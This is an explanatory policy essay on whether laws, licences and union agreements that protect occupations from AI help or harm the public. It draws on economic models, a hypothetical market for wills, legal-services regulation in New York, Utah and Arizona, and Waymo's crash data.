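# Does protecting occupations from AI serve or harm the wider public?

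## What occupational protection against AI is and whose interests it touches

Occupational protection against AI is any law, licence rule or collective agreement that reserves work for people or makes it harder to replace them with AI. Many of the legal tools are older than the technology. Modern licensing laws, for example, began to appear in the United States in the late nineteenth century. Legislators, professional bodies and unions are now applying these tools to software that can hold a conversation, draft a court filing or write a treatment plan. The rules clearly benefit incumbents, the people already working in a protected occupation. People disagree about how the rules affect everyone else, partly because the rules forbid quite different things.

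### Forms of protection

Occupational licensing is the most widespread form of occupational protection in the United States. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) defines a licence as a credential from a government agency that gives a person legal authority to do a specific job. The licence belongs to the worker, not the firm, and usually requires passing an examination. About a fifth of American workers hold one, twice the share who belong to a union. States also use two milder tools: certification, which reserves a job title but leaves the work open to anyone, and registration, which only requires practitioners to notify the state. Certification would let a chatbot counsel people as long as nobody called it a psychologist, whereas licensing can prohibit the counselling itself.

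In 2025 the Illinois General Assembly took the stricter approach with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which reserves therapy for qualified, licensed or certified professionals. Its purpose clause includes unregulated AI systems among the providers from which consumers need protection. The local outlet Southern Illinois Now reported that both chambers passed the Act unanimously and that violators face fines of up to $10,000. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026.

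Unauthorized-practice rules forbid people without a licence to do a profession's work. In a case still pending in October 2026, a federal court in Illinois has to decide whether such rules can apply to a company that runs a chatbot (Kalish 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). The insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, and that the chatbot wrote more than 60 filings for her, which included a fabricated citation. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI partly under an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s that bars unlicensed people from practising law. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool that widens access to justice for people without a lawyer. Such people already use AI a good deal. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of filings by litigants who represent themselves.

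A human-role requirement allows AI software but requires a person to hold a named job or make a named decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), a licensed therapist may not let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time. The system may draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it. The act does not restrict administrative uses, according to a sponsor quoted by the health-technology outlet DHInsights. Therapists may therefore save time on paperwork and drafting, but the rule prevents the larger saving that would come from having one therapist supervise many conversations at once, or no therapist at all.

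Collective agreements can provide the same kind of protection as these laws, but they bind only the employer who signs. The American Federation of Teachers, or AFT (2026), lists among its recent contract wins a memorandum that bars Eastern Illinois University from laying off union-represented staff, or cutting their appointment level, "as a direct result" of using generative AI. The university would not obviously breach this clause if it left posts empty when people retired.

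The mildest protections require employers to inform workers or give them a say before automating, but leave the decision to the employer. The AFT offers its local unions template contract language of this kind, including clauses on shared governance of AI policy and a right to audit generative AI systems. These clauses bind an employer only if it agrees to them. Unions also seek protections through legislation. On September 30, 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) announced that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several bills it had sponsored on AI at work.

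### Who organizes and who does not

Each of these rules exists because somebody asked for it, and the people who ask are seldom the customers. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even if all of them are rational and would gain. Earlier scholars had mostly assumed that they would. A favourable law benefits the whole group, including those who did nothing to get it, and one person's dues will almost never decide whether it passes. Each member therefore does best to let the others pay, and when all of them reason that way, nobody acts.

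The stakes for each person can be lopsided. Suppose a state is deciding whether to let software do the work of an occupation with 10,000 members. If it does, each worker stands to lose $30,000 a year, and each of 30 million customers stands to gain $15.

| | Number of people | Stake of each, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | lose $30,000 | lose $300 million |
| Customers | 30 million | gain $15 | gain $450 million |

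If a dollar counts the same whoever holds it, allowing the software leaves people $150 million a year better off overall. But a worker who may lose $30,000 has good reason to read the bill and call a legislator, while for a customer, just learning that the bill exists would take more time than the $15 at stake is worth. The workers have a concentrated interest, meaning that each has enough at stake for the group to organize in defense of it. The customers share a diffuse public interest, in which nearly everyone has a small stake and few have reason to organize.

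Ten thousand people are already far too many to organize on goodwill, so the common summary of Olson's argument, "small groups organize and large groups do not", fits the example badly. Suppose a campaign to keep the software out costs $3 million, or $300 a worker, and each worker's $300 raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand. The expected return to a worker who pays is $3 a year. On these assumptions, contributing makes sense within the year only for someone whose own stake exceeds the campaign's full $3 million cost. A few large firms might have that much at stake, but no single worker does, and each customer has even less at stake.

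Olson therefore classed occupations as "latent" groups, which act only if something besides the cause itself, which he called a selective incentive, makes members contribute. A union may make membership a condition of the job. Many American states required every practising lawyer to join the state bar association. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with help against malpractice suits and with a journal that, in one Michigan survey, 89 percent of them received. These organizations gained political power as a by-product, since people had joined them for other reasons. The 10,000 workers therefore have an advantage over the customers mainly if a union or association already collects their dues, so that each worker can defend $30,000 by contributing $300.

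Olson (2008) observed in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, that no major country has an organization that includes most consumers and works mainly for them. The unemployed have no such organization either, and people who want to enter a closed profession usually don't. Physicians and lawyers, by contrast, usually organize before manual workers do. Protection won by organizing will tend to depend on the strength of the organization, which may have little to do with how badly AI threatens the work or how much the public would lose if that work disappeared.

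Customers do have an organized ally in the companies that sell AI therapy or AI legal help, which have a large stake in opening those markets. OpenAI's argument about access to justice is an example. Olson thought business was the best-organized interest of all, because most industries contain few enough firms to lobby together without being compelled to. Sellers and customers both want the software allowed, but they want different things on price and liability for bad advice.

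### Why a policymaker agrees

Organization explains who turns up. It does not yet explain why a legislator who also cares about voters would adopt a rule that costs them more than it gives the workers. Carollo and colleagues answer with a model that the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built in 1994 to explain trade tariffs, which they adapt to licensing. Each professional association lets the policymaker know how much support it will give for each possible policy. The policymaker then picks the policy that maximizes

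contributions + ψ × social welfare,

where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the weight on the welfare of society as a whole. If ψ is very large the policymaker behaves like an impartial planner, and if it is zero only contributions count. The contributions need not be bribes. Carollo and colleagues have in mind a mutual understanding that associations tend to back legislators who act in line with their interests.

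Grossman and Helpman proved that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which unorganized people have weight ψ and organized people have weight 1 + ψ. Organized people get the extra 1 because their welfare also counts through their contributions.

In the example, leaving enforcement costs aside, keeping the software out is worth $300 million to the organized workers and costs the unorganized customers $450 million. Under the formula, the policymaker adopts the rule whenever 300 × (1 + ψ) is greater than 450 × ψ, which means whenever ψ is below 2. A policymaker with ψ = 1, who values a dollar of public welfare as highly as a dollar of contributions, still adopts it because the workers' $300 million counts as $600 million. The workers need to contribute only enough to offset the $150 million net loss as the policymaker weighs it. At ψ = 0.1 that is $15 million,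 or $1,500 each, far less than their full stake.

The result depends on which other groups are organized. If AI firms stood to earn $200 million a year from entry and lobbied for it, the threshold would fall from 2 to about 0.29. If customers were organized too, the rule would fail at any value of ψ.

The workers in the example may be defending rent, which is income above what it takes to keep someone in a line of work, earned because competition is restricted. A worker who earns $80,000 but would stay for $50,000 receives $30,000 of rent if a rule against competitors keeps the pay up. The same salary may have contained no rent until cheaper software arrived and the law shut it out.

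Unlike Grossman and Helpman, Carollo and colleagues allow for regulation that raises welfare, since a licence may improve the quality of a service. This could well apply to therapy and legal advice, which economists call credence goods because buyers cannot judge them well even after receiving them. In the example, if bad advice from the software cost the average customer more than $5 a year, the customers' total gain would drop below $300 million, and keeping the software out would be the better policy on money alone. Even so, Carollo and colleagues expect rules to be stricter than they should be wherever meeting them costs the association's members less than it costs other workers. This is the usual case, because incumbents often get exemptions from new requirements. Their model concerns training requirements for people, but a rule that only a person may do the work seems to be an extreme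 case of the same logic, since it costs incumbents nothing and no software can satisfy it.

Evidence from American laws on more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020 supports the view that licensing protects both customers and incumbent workers. States were more likely to license work in which mistakes endanger the customer, and they licensed it earlier. But across nine major occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by over 20 percentage points within five years. Occupations that faced more competition from immigrants during the mass migration from Europe were also more likely to become regulated. This last finding is the nearest historical parallel to AI, since in both cases a new source of labour threatens to push down incumbents' pay. However, the data stop before generative AI reached the market.

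### The public's two stakes

In the example, members of the public were only customers, who want good, cheap services soon. They are also workers and citizens, with a stake in human influence, the ability of people in general to shape what firms, governments and culture do. The $450 million does not include this stake. A nurse may gain from cheap legal advice and still have reason to worry about a society in which employers and governments can do without most people's work. Olson's argument applies even more strongly to influence, because a small loss of it, unlike a higher price, does not appear on a bill. Any defence of human influence may well be a by-product of workers defending their own jobs.

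*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the worry about influence. Its hypothesis is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the roles that institutions depend on, without any sudden takeover by a hostile machine. On this account, people steer economies, states and cultures openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if it were funded by taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one domain would speed up losses in the others, and that the process could become irreversible.

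Critics of occupational protection say it repeats what the craft guilds did. In *Managing the AI Backlash* (2023), Campanella argued that guilds existed mainly to enrich their members at consumers' expense and that today's professional associations descend from them. He expected well-organized lobbies to delay or even derail the adoption of AI in many sectors.

The case for protecting occupations from AI starts with workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that as employers deploy AI, workers need power to counterbalance them. Some defenders add that protection also serves the wider public, because rules that slow the replacement of workers keep institutions dependent on people, and therefore answerable to them, for longer.

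When the Illinois therapy act became law, the legislative director of the state's social workers' association called it "a win for both public protection and professional integrity". Listeners have to decide how far to trust the claim about protecting the public when it is paired with one about the profession. If people attribute such warnings to self-interest, they may come to discount other warnings about AI, including those from people with no job at stake.

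## What keeping AI out of licensed work costs customers

The most common objection to protecting occupations from AI is the cost to customers. If AI could do a job for less but the law reserves it for people, customers keep paying for a person's time, and those who cannot afford it go without. A hypothetical market for wills shows who loses and how much they might lose.

### A market for simple wills

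Suppose that lawyers sell one million simple wills a year at $400 each. In the time it takes to draft one, a lawyer could have earned $250 elsewhere, so the other $150 is rent. If the law let AI companies sell wills directly, competition would push the price down to $100, their cost of supplying one, and people would buy 1.6 million. For simplicity, assume that each dollar off the price raises sales by the same amount.

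The million people who buy a will either way would save $300 each. The other 600,000 would pay at most somewhere between $100 and just under $400 for a will. They value one at $250 on average, so buying it for $100 would gain them an average of $150 each.

| | Effect of keeping AI out, per year |
|---|---|
| Customers who buy a will anyway | lose $300 million |
| Customers who go without | lose $90 million |
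| Lawyers | gain $150 million in rent |
| Everyone together | lose $240 million |

Customers lose $390 million, of which $150 million goes to the lawyers and $240 million goes to nobody. Of that $240 million, $150 million is wasted labour, because each of the million wills uses $250 of a lawyer's time when a machine could have done the job for $100. The labour counts as wasted only if the lawyers could have found other work worth $250. (This sum equals the lawyers' rent only by coincidence.) The other $90 million is deadweight loss, the value of purchases that would have benefited buyer and seller but do not happen because the price is kept high.

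The example also assumes that the AI's wills are as good as the lawyers'. Buyers can't easily check this, because a will takes effect only after the buyer dies. Suppose that 1 in 100 AI-written wills has a hidden defect that costs the heirs $15,000, and that lawyers' wills have none. The average harm is then $150 a will, or $240 million over 1.6 million wills, which cancels the whole net gain from allowing the software.

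A milder rule would let the AI draft the will but require a lawyer to check it. If a check takes $50 of a lawyer's time and lawyers compete to provide it, a will costs $150 and 1.5 million people buy one. Compared with no rule at all, customers lose $77.5 million, about a third of the net loss from keeping AI out. The check is worth its cost if it prevents roughly $50 of harm per will. Some people already do this. A reader of the blog AI as Normal Technology described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a lawyer to review it, which cost a fraction of the fee for a full consultation.

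### What economists have measured

Estimates from real markets come mostly from licences that keep out people rather than AI. A 2015 White House report that reviewed earlier American studies estimated that licensing raises prices by 3 to 16 percent. Prices alone don't show whether licensing is worthwhile, because customers may be getting something better for the extra money.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh both sides. They used differences in what states license. Minnesota, for instance, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. With data from a federal household survey that has asked about licences since 2015, they compared states where the share of an occupation's workers who hold a licence is unusually large with states where it is unusually small, adjusting for what is typical of each state and occupation.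 This comparison isolates the effect of licensing only if the states' choices are otherwise more or less arbitrary, which they have to assume.

Going from no licensing to full licensing raised an occupation's wages by 15 percent and cut its employment by 29 percent. Customers valued licensed work more highly, but their extra willingness to pay covered only 80 percent of the rise in price. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12 percent of the value that workers and customers together got from the occupation's services.

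Workers bore about 70 percent of that loss and customers 30 percent. Workers lost out despite higher wages because those wages made up for only about 60 percent of the time and money that new entrants spent on the required training, which often takes years. Incumbents who are exempt from the training get the higher wages without having to do it.

Every state licenses lawyers and doctors, so there is no unlicensed state to compare them with, and Kleiner and Soltas call their main findings uninformative about such professions. They did find that customers valued a licence more in occupations that more states license. Extending this pattern to occupations that every state licenses, they estimated that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50 percent, which would be enough to make licensing worthwhile. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, but it comes from two economists who otherwise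 favour lighter licensing.

Their method also leaves out harm to bystanders and measures customers' gains by what they will pay. That measure is a serious limitation for a credence good. Customers may pay more for a licensed lawyer's advice because it is better, or because they trust the licence more than it deserves, and their willingness to pay would be the same in both cases.

Evidence of restricted supply is more direct in medicine, though it does not show how much customers lose. On his blog Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor quotes a 2026 article by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson on competition among physicians. Between 1980 and 2025, the American population grew by 50 percent and the number of people over 80 nearly tripled, but first-year places in traditional medical schools rose by only 34 percent. Each place had 2.3 applicants in 2025. The country has 2.7 practising physicians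 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The newest figures cover many more countries but support weaker conclusions. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combines existing data with new surveys from countries including India, Mexico and South Africa. Across 44 countries, the share of workers who need a licence ranged from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India. Licensed workers earned 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones, depending on how they were compared. Countries with more licensing also tended to be poorer and worse governed, but Hartley and Kleiner do not claim that licensing is the cause. Poor countries may adopt licences to improve shoddy services, or weak institutions may lead to both licensing and poverty. Taylor is also cautious about comparisons with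 countries such as India and Nigeria, where much of the workforce is untaxed and unregulated.

### The defence of licensing

The legal scholars Pasquale and Vaheesan argue in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)* that economists who attack licensing count too few of its benefits. They write that customers often can't judge the quality of medical treatment or legal representation even after receiving it, and that in other trades a single mistake can be disastrous, as when an untrained plumber floods a block of flats. They add that the prospect of higher pay may draw more diligent people into an occupation, so that better service later makes up for some of what customers lose through higher prices.

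*The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)* says the evidence that licensing rules are too broad is thin, and suggests that some occupations need more training requirements. One of its examples is Virginia, where 43 children died in unlicensed day care over ten years. That figure is weak evidence for licensing without the death rate in licensed day care for comparison. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing, says that existing evidence does not support the claim that licences keep out low-quality providers. Kleiner and Soltas's results do not fully support either side, because customers valued licensed work more, but not by enough to cover the higher price.

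Pasquale and Vaheesan's deeper disagreement is about what licensing is for. They see the wage premium as a benefit in its own right, because limits on entry restore some of the bargaining power workers lost as unions declined and employers grew stronger. They ask whether a town would be better off with 100 hairdressers making $10,000 a year than with 50 making $20,000. The hairdressers earn $1 million in total either way, but if they all work the same hours, the town with 50 gets half as many haircuts for that money, and the other 50 people have to find something else to do. Whether that is an improvement depends on what those people do instead and on whether the customers are richer or poorer than the hairdressers.

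The point about bargaining power does apply to AI, because the gains from letting AI in could go to its owners. In the wills example, competition passed the whole saving to customers. Suppose instead that one company controls the software. Lawyers could cut their price to $250 before other work paid better, so the company would charge just under $250 and sell 1.3 million wills.

| Gain or loss from letting AI in, per year | Competing AI companies | One AI company |
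|---|---|---|
| Customers | gain $390 million | gain $172.5 million |
| Lawyers | lose $150 million | lose $150 million |
| AI companies | no profit | gain $195 million |
| Everyone together | gain $240 million | gain $217.5 million |

Society gains almost as much in the second case, but half of what used to go to lawyers or be lost to inefficiency becomes the AI company's profit. Someone who cares about the balance between workers and capital could reasonably object, but that would be at least as good a reason to break up or tax the company as to ban the software.

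### Why software may not behave like human rivals

The 3 to 16 percent range probably understates the cost to customers when the excluded competitor is software. If a licence has added 3 to 16 percent to the price of a $400 will, removing it saves the customer between $12 and $55. Letting in AI saves $300 in the example. Human competitors can undercut a licensed worker only so far, because they have to make a living too, and they can serve only so many people. Software is much less limited in how little it can charge and how many people it can serve.

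The 12 percent welfare loss from licensing does not apply to a ban on AI either. Most of that loss came from the training that new entrants had to pay for. Keeping AI out requires no extra training, so that cost disappears, and workers gain while customers lose. A training requirement may also make practitioners better at their jobs, which a ban on software does not do. Such a ban can benefit customers only by preventing harm from bad software, so studies of whether licensed people outperform unlicensed people are not much of a guide to its benefits.

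AI may harm customers in a different way than human professionals do. A careless lawyer harms his or her own clients, but a fault in a popular model recurs in every will it drafts until someone notices. The fault is then easier to correct, since one update fixes it for every future customer. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart in the licensing studies.

The losses may also be smaller than the example suggests, because licensing rules are harder to enforce against AI than against an unlicensed electrician. People can ask a general-purpose chatbot for a will whatever the rules say about who may sell one. Companies with reputations and assets to protect will take the rules more seriously, so the rules would probably keep out specialized tools built and tested for one legal task. Customers would then be left with general chatbots that nobody designed for that task.

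### Legal help and the people who go without

American law is the natural test case because so many Americans go without a lawyer. A critic writing on LexBlog (2026), a network of legal blogs, cites estimates that as many as 74 percent of the public lack legal services they need, mostly because they cannot afford them. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a legal need.

American debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). More than 70 percent of the people sued lose by default because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding is not complicated. New York provides a form with boxes to tick, but one of them is for invoking "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay.

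A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in that form. It feared that this might break New York's unauthorized-practice rule, so it asked a federal court to declare the help protected speech. The judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. That leaves the volunteers' help in legal doubt, and a chatbot explaining the same tick-box form can hardly be on safer legal ground.

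LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, has faced the same kind of uncertainty for years. Customers in Missouri sued it in 2011, and it settled by paying compensation and changing its business. Similar disputes followed in North Carolina, California and New Jersey. The company stayed in the market, but later entrants could see that selling cheap legal documents brings legal bills. The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Access to Justice* says that such rules have slowed the spread of tools for wills, divorces and landlord disputes, but have also sometimes stopped fraudsters who preyed on people desperate for cheap help.

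In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six realistic legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with a specialized legal tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and o1-preview raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent. But o1-preview also introduced some made-up material, while the work of students using Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, contained about as much as that of students working without AI.

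The models have improved a great deal since that trial, so its figures probably understate the productivity gains from today's tools. But the students had legal training and could catch many of the mistakes, so the trial is better evidence about lawyers who use AI, which protection mostly permits, than about a tenant who uses it alone. The rules against outside competition also make it easier for a lawyer who drafts a will in half the time to keep the saving.

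For someone who would otherwise have no legal help at all, a tool that is right most of the time may be a large improvement. But its mistakes can also burden other people. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI, for example, is about the burden that chatbot-written filings put on the other side. Bibas, a federal appeals judge, argues for wider access to AI legal help and wants courts to keep enforcing the rules that require litigants to verify what they file. This approach penalizes bad filings while leaving the tool available to people who use it carefully.

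### New York's chatbot bill

The effect of a restriction depends heavily on its wording, as New York's Senate Bill S7263 shows. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the sponsors' first version would have restricted chatbots from giving "substantive" responses or advice that would amount to practising law or certain other professions without a licence if a person gave it. The first version of the companion bill, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), also barred "any medical or psychological advice". Customers could have sued for their losses, and a company could not have avoided liability by warning them that they were talking to a machine. A company whose chatbot drafted a New Yorker's will would therefore have taken a real risk of being sued.

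The argument for the bill was that it would protect consumers. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies warned that unregulated chatbots giving professional advice could mislead people and expose them to harm. But the committee had doubts about a bill that also covered interior design and land surveying. It urged legislators to take one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake.

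Critics thought the bill went far beyond its stated purpose. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, a March 2026 opinion article in Bloomberg Government, accepted that a chatbot which claims to be a lawyer and invents a bar number is dangerous. But it objected that the bill would leave courts to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. The LexBlog critic blamed pressure from the organized bar. The committee's memorandum lends this some support, since lawyers backed a bill that would have shielded them from competition. However, they also asked for a narrower list of professions, and the memorandum represented only the committee's views, not those of the whole association.

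On May 26, 2026, the New York State Senate rewrote the bill as *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025). Under the new text, an operator may not "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a person. Operators are not liable when a user deliberately gets around their safeguards. The attorney general would enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The new text also removes the right to sue that the earlier version gave customers.

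This change moves the bill much of the way from restricting who can do the work to restricting who can claim the title. Under the bill, an operator would still face legal trouble if its chatbot posed as an attorney, but probably not if the chatbot drafted a will without posing as anyone. New York's older unauthorized-practice rules would still apply. The rewritten version would cost customers far less than the original and keep most of the protection against deception.

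Neither version has become law. LegiScan's tracking page, *NY S07263* (2025), shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026. The legislature adjourned that week, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* does not list the bill among the AI measures that passed.

### What else keeps legal help expensive

AI might not make most legal services cheap even if lawyers had no protection from it. Curl and colleagues name professional rules as one of three bottlenecks, and the other two would remain after deregulation.

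The second is that much legal work is a contest. A client wants to win or to settle well, and this depends on being better prepared than the other side. If AI lets both sides produce twice as many motions for the same money, each may file twice as many. Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. Better search tools should have made it cheaper to exchange evidence before trial, but lawyers could also demand more documents and overwhelm opponents with them. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on what caused the rise is limited, and nobody knows what those costs would have been if documents had stayed on paper.

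The third bottleneck is human attention. Judges have to read what the parties file, and clients need time to understand what they sign. Curl and colleagues cite a prediction by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation to between two and five times its current level. Without more judges, cheaper filing could lead to longer waits or hastier decisions.

A simple will mostly avoids both problems, since it has no opponent and usually no judge. In their reply to the blog reader, Curl and colleagues said they expect AI to lower the cost of such work. Wills are therefore close to the best case for the critics of protection, and the $390 million should not be scaled up to the whole legal market. Debt collection falls in between. It is a contest, but most defendants never show up, so some cheap initial help could matter a good deal before any arms race begins.

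Ownership rules may matter as much as the rules about who can give advice. Most American states stop anyone but lawyers from owning or investing in a law firm, which keeps firms small. In a 2017 survey, lawyers serving ordinary clients were paid for 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding customers and collecting payment. Clients paid about $260 an hour, while the lawyers effectively received $25 to $40. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that larger businesses with shared billing and marketing could sell legal help for $30 to $50 an hour. AI could also do some of that office work, which unauthorized-practice rules don't prohibit.

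David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford Law School is more doubtful that professional rules are the main obstacle. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom on the Puzzle of Anemic Legal Tech* (2026), he blames the economics of the market. Companies selling legal help to ordinary people have thin margins, and they must keep finding new customers because most people need a given service only once and may not realize they need it. He thinks lifting the lawyers' monopoly would give these companies "room to breathe" but could not solve the problem alone. This seems right for a company that sells only wills, but it applies less to makers of general-purpose chatbots, who do not need to find a new customer for each will because their customers already use the product for other things.

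### Looser rules in Utah and Arizona

Two states have relaxed their rules on legal services. Utah lets businesses apply for waivers from its ownership and unauthorized-practice rules through a supervised trial scheme called a sandbox. Arizona abolished its restrictions on who may own a law firm or share in the firm's fees. Both reforms cover more than AI, and Arizona's is more about who may run a legal business than whether software may give advice.

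The evidence on harm is encouraging but limited. Curl and colleagues report that Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints in total, though they note concerns about private equity owners and about investors who finance mass injury lawsuits. Few complaints are weak evidence of quality, because clients who received bad advice may not know it. A better test would have independent lawyers review a sample of the work. *Legal Market Decartelization*, a law review article on the same reforms, cautions that justified irritation with lawyers' self-interest has led critics to understate the risks of deregulation.

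The evidence on price is even thinner. The number of authorized businesses in Arizona grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025, which suggests that the old rules had been holding back firms that wanted to enter, but this growth does not show that clients pay less. To test that, researchers would need to compare fees for the same service before and after the change, ideally against fees in a similar state that kept its rules.

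In Utah the number fell from 39 to 11 over the same period, after the state's supreme court raised the requirements for taking part. Lawyers and commerce groups had petitioned the supreme courts of both Utah and Arizona to limit the reforms, and Arizona's declined. Utah tightened its requirements despite little evidence of harm to consumers, which fits the critics' account of how incumbents defend their position. Utah also had the more direct test of relaxed unauthorized-practice rules, and now few businesses are left there to learn from.

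Colorado has taken a less formal route. Its authorities published a policy of not prosecuting AI tools that aim to improve access to justice, according to Thomson Reuters. The policy's principles include telling consumers plainly what the service can and cannot do, and keeping a lawyer involved. How much the lawyer's involvement costs customers will depend on how closely each case has to be reviewed. Checking one in every fifty wills adds very little to the price, but redoing the work could bring it most of the way back to $400.

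## What delay costs in road safety and medicine

Where a protected service affects health or safety, keeping AI out can injure people as well as raise prices. An overpriced will mainly hurts the person who needs one, but a car can also hurt a pedestrian who had no say in who or what was driving it. Lifting the restriction later prevents further injuries but does not help people who have already been hurt.

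### How to estimate the harm

The harm from delay is the product of three quantities:

use forgone each year × (harm per use from people − harm per use from AI) × years of delay the rule causes.

For taxis, use could be measured in miles driven and harm in injury crashes per mile. If the AI is more dangerous than the people it would replace, the human rate of harm minus the AI rate is negative, and the delay prevents injuries.

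The years of delay are the hardest to establish, because they depend on what would have happened without the rule. If a city bans driverless taxis for four years, but the cars could not have handled its snow for the first three, the ban causes only one year of delay. It may cause more, though, because a company that expects to be shut out has less reason to develop cars that can drive in snow.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

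Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

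| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rates as exactly known. Even so, having only three serious crashes leaves real doubt about whether the reduction is nearer 85 or 99 percent.

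Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only about half the 169 expected of human drivers, so these make up almost half of its total. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, so many of the people who benefit are not Waymo's customers.

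Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require and publishes the data for others to check. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The results have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the mix of crash types, cites an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles.

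Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo did the comparison together, so it is not fully independent either.

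A larger problem is that the results may not apply elsewhere. The human benchmark leaves out freeways and includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, experienced taxi driver. Waymo also acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, but some of the fiercest disputes are in Massachusetts, New York and Minneapolis, which get a lot of it. A good safety record for one company's taxis is also little evidence that another company's taxis, or heavy trucks on freeways, are safe.

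### Rules that require a person on board

Unions and their allies have mostly asked for a human-role requirement, which lets a vehicle drive itself but requires a person to be in it. In California, the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed bills to require a trained operator in heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since written rules that let companies apply to test and deploy these trucks with nobody aboard, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

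On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California (2026) announced a lawsuit accusing the department of circumventing the law. The union says the suit would protect the public from dangerous trucks. A critic at the free-market R Street Institute calls it obstruction by a union that used to adapt to new technology (*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*, 2026). Waymo's record cannot settle this dispute because it comes from passenger cars on city streets. The state's next governor may have to choose between organized labour and a priority of the tech industry (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026).

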